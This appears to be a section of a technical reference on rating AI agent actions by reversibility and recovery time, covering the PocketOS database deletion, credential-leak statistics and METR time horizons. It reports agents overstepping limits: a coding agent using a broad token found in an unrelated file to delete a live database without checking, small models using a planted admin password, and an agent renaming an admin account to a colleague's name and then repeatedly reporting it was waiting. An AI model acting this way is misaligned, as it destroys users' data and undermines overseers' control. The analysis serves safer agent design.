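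According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains with Railway's command-line tool. Neither account gives the date Crane created it, although Abdelwahab describes it as long-lived.

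The token allowed far more than domain changes. Abdelwahab says it had Railway's broadest access level, which covers everything in a customer's account. Crane says that PocketOS didn't know this and that Railway didn't warn him when he created the token.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, for a single workspace, project or environment, but accepts that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. None of these tokens is restricted to one kind of task, such as managing domains. If PocketOS's domains belonged to its live environment, a token limited to that environment might still have allowed the live database to be deleted.

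The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but both accounts reproduce the deletion request.

Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so Crane believed they had been deleted too. The newest backup he could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails as customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

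Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all its data back. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the recovery came two days after the deletion.

Some later accounts differ. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly says the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In both first-hand accounts, the request went to Railway with a Railway token. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and says the backups could not be recovered. Crane believed this when he wrote his post, but Railway later recovered the data.

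### Two clocks

The data disappeared within nine seconds of the agent's request, and Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of it. Whether the deletion could still be reversed by then depended on how the agent had deleted the volume. Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its dashboard, but no time to reverse one made through the API. It has since extended the 48 hours to the API.

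The other period to measure began when Crane created the token. From then on, any program that could read the file could delete the database, but nothing visibly changed until the agent deleted it. Before then, Crane could have prevented the deletion by revoking the token, and he would only have had to create another one for the next domain change. He had no reason to revoke it, because it worked and he didn't know what else it allowed.

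A person created this token, but an agent that creates a token or shares a folder also grants access that someone may use at an unknown later time. A rating for the deletion covers only the nine seconds, but the rating for creating the token also has to cover the unknown time before anyone used it.

Railway's 48-hour rule made every existing account token less dangerous without changing the tokens. A grant's rating therefore depends on the reversibility of the actions it allows, and somebody has to update the rating when those actions change.

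### A constant rate of misuse

A simple model assumes that misuse, whether through error or theft, occurs at a constant rate $\lambda$. The chance of at least one misuse within time $t$ is then

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose misuse occurs on average once every ten years, so that $\lambda$ is 0.1 per year.

| How long the grant has existed | Chance of misuse so far |
|---|---|
| One hour | 0.001%, or about 1 in 88,000 |
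| One year | 9.5% |
| Five years | 39% |
| Ten years | 63% |

A permission grant that expires after an hour stays in the first row of the table. A permanent grant moves to a lower row, and the chance that someone misuses it approaches 100%.

Short grants are still safer when the agent needs access often. If it needs an hour every working day, one-hour grants expose the system for 250 hours a year. The chance of misuse is about 0.3%, compared with 9.5% for a grant that is always open. However, somebody has to approve 250 requests or write a program that does.

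Regular reviews also help, though less. If an administrator removes unneeded grants once a year, each one lasts six months on average, and the chance of misuse before its removal is about 4.8%. With a review every 90 days, the chance falls to about 1.2%.

In practice, the risk of damage varies over time and is highest while an agent is using its access. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake during the hour it works, a one-hour limit on its access does not reduce that chance.

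The risk can also jump when something blocks the agent's task, as the mismatched credential did at PocketOS. In another part of their study, Kaya and colleagues gave small language models restricted access to databases and left the password for an account with unrestricted access in one of the tables. The models used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, usually after the database had refused one of their requests. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20. In a task designed to tempt the models into using the password, they never found it, but they guessed at administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials. The databases refused every attempt. Larger models may behave differently.

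Theft usually happens in stages. Schneier's *A Taxonomy of Access Control* describes a scheme by Ittay Eyal in which a key is always in one of four states: safe (only the user has it), loss (nobody has it), leak (both the user and an attacker have it), or theft (only the attacker has it). Each change of state has its own probability.

Even two stages change the result for short grants. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a key leaks and $\beta$ the rate at which somebody misuses it after a leak. For a short time $t$, the chance that both happen is about

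$$\frac{\alpha \beta t^2}{2}$$

If keys leak once in ten years and misuse follows after a day on average, the chance of misuse within one year is still 9.5%. Within one hour, it is about 1 in 4 million, compared with 1 in 88,000 under the constant-rate model, because the leak and the misuse must both happen within that hour. The constant-rate model therefore understates how well a short grant protects against theft and overstates how well it protects against the agent's own mistakes.

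### How soon keys are found and how long they work

The best data on these stages come from keys that developers accidentally published in their code. For *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), Meli, McNiece and Reaves searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for almost six months in 2017 and 2018. Their method could find 99% of newly added files containing keys almost as soon as they appeared. They found leaks in more than 100,000 projects, with thousands of new keys leaked every day.

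*How bad can it git?* (2019), a blog summary of that paper, says the researchers' own search found keys in a median of 20 seconds, with a range from half a second to over four minutes. Attackers could have matched these times, since the search needed only one ordinary GitHub account, but the figures don't show how soon attackers found the keys.

Most of the keys stayed online for weeks or longer. The owner has to revoke a key, not just delete it from the latest version of the code, because Git keeps the earlier versions.

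Many owners of leaked keys never revoke them. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, counted 28.6 million new keys and passwords in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It also checked whether keys that worked when it first found them still worked in 2026.

| Year in which GitGuardian found the key | Share still valid in 2026 |
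|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If keys from different years are comparable, owners revoke about a quarter of them fairly soon and then largely stop. Revoking 23% of the remaining keys every year would leave 35% after four years, far below the 64% that GitGuardian found. Most of the 2022 keys still work, so their lifetimes are censored in the sense used for code releases, and the data show only that the median is probably more than about four years. The figures also exclude keys that GitGuardian cannot test, including 46% of the critical ones.

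GitGuardian attributes the delay to fear of outages. Revoking a key takes seconds, but any program that relies on it then stops working, and the team may not know which programs those are. Withdrawing access can therefore be risky too, and an agent that does it without checking could shut down a live service.

An agent may come across many such keys. GitGuardian examined machines compromised in one large attack and found that 44% held more than ten keys or passwords. Most of the machines were automated build servers, not developers' own computers.

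### Ten hours at Railway

Railway's own breach in October 2026 shows how much can happen before a revocation. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026), an attacker stole a credential from one of the company's build servers at 07:28 UTC on 20 October. Railway had meant the credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it.

Unusual requests triggered an alert at 13:58, and Railway revoked the credential at 17:28. So $D + N$ was six and a half hours, and $R$ was three and a half hours. By then the attacker had read passwords and settings from other customers' builds and copied Railway's own source code, which helped them find more ways in. Railway expelled them the next morning.

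Revoking the credential stopped further use of it but couldn't recover the copied code. The attacker obtained data from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that people used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in unauthorised AI charges. Each customer whose data was taken also had to revoke and replace their own keys.

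### One class for every access change

Waghmare and Sufi's register puts every change to access in R3, however easy it is to reset, so an agent must always ask for approval first. The main argument is that nobody knows at the time of the call how people will use the access, so the result could be anything from no effect to a permanent loss. Approval beforehand is also the only check that doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem later.

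Approval helps only if the person can see what they are approving. Crane created the PocketOS token himself, and a request that read "create a token for domain changes" would probably have looked harmless to him. A useful request would also have listed what else the token allowed, including deleting databases.

The objection to a single class is that it treats trivial grants the same as serious ones. Letting a colleague comment on the canteen menu for an hour needs the same approval as creating a token for the whole company account. If 98 of 100 requests are trivial, people will get used to clicking "yes" before they reach the two serious ones.

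R3 may also be too low for some grants. Sufi reviewed the register and moved 20 of the 33 R3 tools up to R4 and only two down to R2. This is weak evidence about access, because R3 also contains unrelated tools and AI proposed most of the ratings. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether edits to files and databases can be undone, but they didn't test whether revoking access works.

A more precise rule would give each grant the class of the worst action it allows. Permission to edit a private document with a version history might be R1, and permission for an outsider to read salary records would be R4. The PocketOS token would also have been R4 in April, because Railway then offered customers no way to undo a deletion made through the API. With the 48-hour window, the power to delete through the API might count as R1 or R2, though the token's other powers could still keep the token in R4.

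The register's rules for a call's arguments could express this, since a grant's arguments might include the person, folder, role and end date.

Many ready-made roles include at least one drastic power, so rating each role by its worst action would put most of them in R4. Companies could avoid this by creating narrower roles, but only where the service they use allows it.

### What an expiry date changes

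An expiry date ends access even if nobody notices a mistake. If Crane's token had been set to expire after an hour, the agent could not have used it unless Crane had created it less than an hour earlier.

A token's expiry doesn't make the actions taken with it easier to undo. RESTHeart, a cloud service for building on databases, offers one token that lasts 15 minutes and has full administrator rights within a single service, and another that lasts from 30 days to a year but can't cancel services or manage the customer's team. The first is much less likely to turn up in a forgotten file. But 15 minutes is a hundred times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, so the short-lived token gives little protection against an agent that makes a mistake while using it.

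Expiry limits when misuse can start, but not how long its effects take to show. If the colleague opens the salary records ten minutes into a one-hour grant, the company may find out only when she mentions a figure in a pay negotiation a year later.

An expiry date can also fail completely if the grant includes the power to create other grants. An agent with administrator rights for an hour could create a permanent account in the first minute. An expiry date should therefore count in a register only when the temporary access can't be used to create access that lasts longer.

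An end date could justify a lower class for low-risk grants. An agent might share a private, versioned document with a colleague for a day without asking, as long as the company keeps old versions for more than a day. Access to salary records should stay in the same class even with an end date, because one reading is enough to do the harm. The record of the grant should still include the end date, because it makes that reading less likely.

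End dates can also cause problems. Access that expires halfway through a database migration can leave the data half-converted, and people who have had this happen may ask for access for much longer next time.

Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service with short-lived tokens for workspaces and projects that the customer chooses. An agent can still misuse a tool that it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The 48-hour window for deletions would have given Crane plenty of time, since he noticed within minutes. But the agent deleted his database on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have ended on Sunday, before a company that closed for the weekend came back.

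## How the ratings compare with measured task duration

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the recovery took about two days. METR's time horizon is based on how long a task would take a skilled person, not on how long the agent's action or the recovery takes. METR has timed people on far more tasks than anyone has measured for how soon effects show or how long recovery takes. If longer tasks also had later or more lasting effects, a company could skip the ratings and watch its agents more closely on longer tasks.

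### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted most of a set of about 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, took seconds, and the longest took 30 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. When a task had no usable human time, a researcher estimated the length.

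Agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success $p$ on a task of length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability of success is 50%. For a model with an $h$ of eight hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the probability is 89% on a one-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 25% on a 24-hour task.

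This model's 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Neither level helps much in deciding whether an agent may do something irreversible. A company that would accept one failure in 100 needs the 99% horizon, which is about five minutes for the same model by the formula. But the curve is unreliable at such high success rates. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

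Whether an attempt succeeds also doesn't show whether it caused harm. An agent can fail by giving up, which leaves everything as it was, or succeed after doing damage that the scoring program doesn't check for.

### The November 2026 figures

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

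METR needed new tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the older set, which had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In a March analysis of the older set, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the new estimates are equally rough, a task listed at 27 hours could take a person anywhere from about 7 hours to more than 100. The horizon is less uncertain than the time for any single task, because errors in different tasks partly cancel out.

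The trend in time horizons is less sensitive to the method of analysis than the individual horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

The shape of the curve can also shorten a model's horizon when its record improves. In its March analysis, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because, with no failures on those tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

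Equal ratios of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

Horizons also vary greatly by type of work. In its January note, METR put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks where a model has to read and operate a screen. If that ratio still held, a model with a 27-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 16 to 41 minutes on tasks such as clicking through a bank's website.

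### How long agents run

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent works on it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend heavily on the company supplying the model and on how the agent is set up.

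Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

| Measure | Whose time | Figure |
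|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 | A skilled person's | Nearly 5 hours |
| METR's 50% horizon for the best public models, November 2026 | A skilled person's | Up to 27 hours |
| Median Claude Code turn | The agent's | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn, early January 2026 | The agent's | Over 45 minutes |

Anthropic warns against comparing the two measures directly. METR's tests have no user to interrupt the agent, whereas Claude Code often stops to ask a question. Turns can also get shorter as models improve, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and several copies can split it. Nearly all the turns involved programming, so they don't show how long an agent takes to pay invoices or answer customers.

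Running time does affect one part of recovery, because a person who notices a mistake while the agent is working can stop it before it does anything else. New Claude Code users interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also approved all actions in advance in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Instead of checking each action beforehand, they more often relied on stopping the agent when they noticed a problem.

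That can work when a mistake shows on the screen at once, as a failed test does, but not with the altered invoice.

### What the test tasks left out

The 2025 tasks were poorly suited to studying reversibility. Kwa and colleagues report that a single mistake rarely ruined an attempt and that little changed unless the agent changed it. In a shared budget or a customer's inbox, by contrast, other people keep making changes while the agent works.

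To compare their tasks with real work, the researchers rated most of the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors. Two concern recovery. A task is "not easily resettable" if nobody can easily return its environment to its starting state. It has "irreversible mistake availability" if the agent could make a mistake that it can't undo. The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, so a typical task lacked most of the factors.

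Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. The messiness score adds irreversibility to unrelated factors such as novelty and limited resources, so a task could score three without allowing any irreversible mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show that irreversibility made the tasks harder.

The omission is partly due to the way such tests repeat each task. METR now runs each agent six times on every task, starting afresh each time. It couldn't do that with a task that emailed a real customer, because the customer would receive six emails and the earlier ones would affect the later replies. A test of irreversible actions therefore has to simulate the outside world, as POLAR's airline tasks do.

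METR's newer tasks are longer, and some are more open-ended. In one that Faisal describes, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of them good enough. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. These tasks need more judgement than the older ones, but a poor design or a wrong score has no effect outside the test. An agent could therefore do well on both and still be careless with actions that affect other people, such as sending emails.

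Performance in real work can also be much lower than the horizons suggest. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam estimated it from data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about their own use of AI. By his estimate, the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80% success rate. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high.

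### Ninety-eight actions and two effects

A long run may contain very few actions that matter to anyone else. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server.

The agent had logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for Alex. It then sent a different colleague its question addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions. The agent had copied no code, and the account still had the wrong name.

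Only two of the 98 actions, the new name and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Both came before the waiting began, so the effects would have been the same if the agent had stopped then, which would have made the run much shorter, or if it had waited a week.

In a real company, an administrator could restore the account's name in seconds. The agent could also write to the colleague again to explain the mistake, so the message was probably compensable. The wrong name would have been visible in the chat directory at once, so $D$ is close to zero, but $N$ could have been long. The evidence appeared in two of the agent's observations, and the agent never reacted to it.

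Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent actually takes. Repeated failures can turn a 20-step task into an 80-step run. An unusually long run can therefore be a sign that an agent is stuck, but the agent may have taken harmful actions long before then.

Task scoring can miss such actions. This task required copied code and a running server. If the agent had renamed the account and then found the right colleague, it could have met both requirements and left the wrong name in place. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish completing a task from completing it using only authorised actions.

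### Where errors enter a run

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents working together, which did not include the chat run. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the original error came a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and its symptom was 67% of the run.

The researchers placed the symptom at the step where the agents gave their failing answer or the run ended. The gap between an early error and its symptom is therefore long almost by definition, even if someone reading the log could have seen the problem immediately. This means the gap doesn't measure the delay to observable effect.

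Their data on evidence are more useful for estimating $D$. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error occurred, so $D$ would have been zero for a person reading along. The agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68, so their main difficulty was noticing it or taking it seriously.

Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Often the agents chose a different next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so restored agents would probably have repeated it.

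A language model, Claude, made all these annotations by following a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues give no figures for agreement with human annotators. They did compare its choices with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. Claude's step was within one step of the human-labeled step in 52 of the 88 runs. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is reasonable because Claude's task was to find the first error, while the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

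None of the 95 runs changed a shared system or an outside party's system. They can show how an error spreads among agents, but not how long a customer or a bank would take to notice it. The timescales also differ, since 67% of a 22-minute run with evenly spaced steps is about 15 minutes, while the delays for payments, releases and permissions can last months.

### The four actions side by side

The table sets task duration beside delay and recovery for the four mistakes that opened this reference. A dagger marks an illustrative value.

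| Mistake | Skilled person's time | Delay to observable effect, $D$ | Recovery window, $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the wrong account | 5 minutes† | 1 day† if the statement names the recipient, or a month† if it doesn't | None for a wire, about 8 days for an ACH reversal, 120 days† for a card dispute |
| Emailing a customer the wrong price | 10 minutes† | Under an hour† if the customer writes back | Up to 30 seconds to cancel the message, or until the customer orders to correct it |
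| Releasing a faulty tax calculation | 4 hours† | Up to 3 months† | For the code, as long as the old version still works with the current data; for statements already sent, none |
| Sharing a folder of salary records | 1 minute† | Almost none for someone who checks the permissions; otherwise possibly years | Until the colleague reads the records |

The release is the longest task in these examples and its effects take a long time to show, but the effects of sharing the folder, the shortest task, may take even longer. The payment row is the clearest evidence against using duration as a rating, because paying an invoice takes five minutes whatever the method, while the window for getting the money back ranges from nothing to four months.

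The delay also depends on people and institutions that don't speed up when the agent does. An agent may write the email in four seconds instead of ten minutes, but the customer takes just as long to read it. Security flaws can stay in code for years whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Speed does change how much damage can build up before the first evidence appears. If an agent repeats the same mistake without a break and each action takes time $\tau$, the number of wrong actions by then is about

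$$\frac{D}{\tau}$$

Suppose a supplier list contains the wrong account numbers and the first evidence appears after one day. A person who makes a payment every five minutes will have made 96 wrong payments in an eight-hour day. An agent that makes one every ten seconds, day and night, will have made 8,640. Each payment has the same delay and recovery window in both cases, but the agent leaves 90 times as many payments to recover.

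METR's measure of task duration doesn't include how many times a task is repeated. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. That makes sense for measuring ability, since many people could share the work. By the same reasoning, sending 8,640 payments counts as a very short task done 8,640 times. A company that wants to limit the damage should cap the number or total value of payments within the time $D$, which it can do without knowing how hard the work is.

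### Duration as a warning sign

It is still reasonable to give long tasks more attention. They usually involve more actions, so even at the 0.8% rate of irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample, a long task is more likely to include one. They are also likely to be messier, with more people involved and more changes along the way.

Humans also tend to oversee demanding tasks less. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic suggests that experienced users, who allow agents more freedom, may also give them harder tasks.

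These figures compare levels of complexity, not duration. An agent can finish a complex task quickly but spend hours on a simple one, such as renaming 50,000 photographs.

Even if long tasks are riskier, most of the risk can lie in short ones. Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks, of which 80 would take a person less than an hour and 20 would take longer. One in five of the short tasks includes an irreversible action, compared with half of the long ones. Someone who supervises only the long tasks will miss 16 of the 26 tasks with an irreversible action and sit through ten tasks that didn't need supervision.

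Any rule based on running time would have left the PocketOS deletion unsupervised, because it took nine seconds and no plausible threshold is that low. A rule based on the person's time would probably have left it unsupervised too, since the agent was doing a routine job when it came across the token. Renaming the account in the chat run was likewise a single quick action within a job that sounded harmless.

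One of METR's eight-hour tasks shows the opposite error. The agent has to make a Python program run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. The program does backtesting, which tests trading decisions on past data. The work is difficult and an agent may make many mistakes, but no money moves and nobody outside the test sees the result. Deleting the agent's files undoes everything.

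Putting the faster program into use at a trading firm would be a different action and should be rated separately. It might take an engineer five minutes, but if the new version contained a small arithmetic error, the firm might trade on the wrong results for months before finding out.
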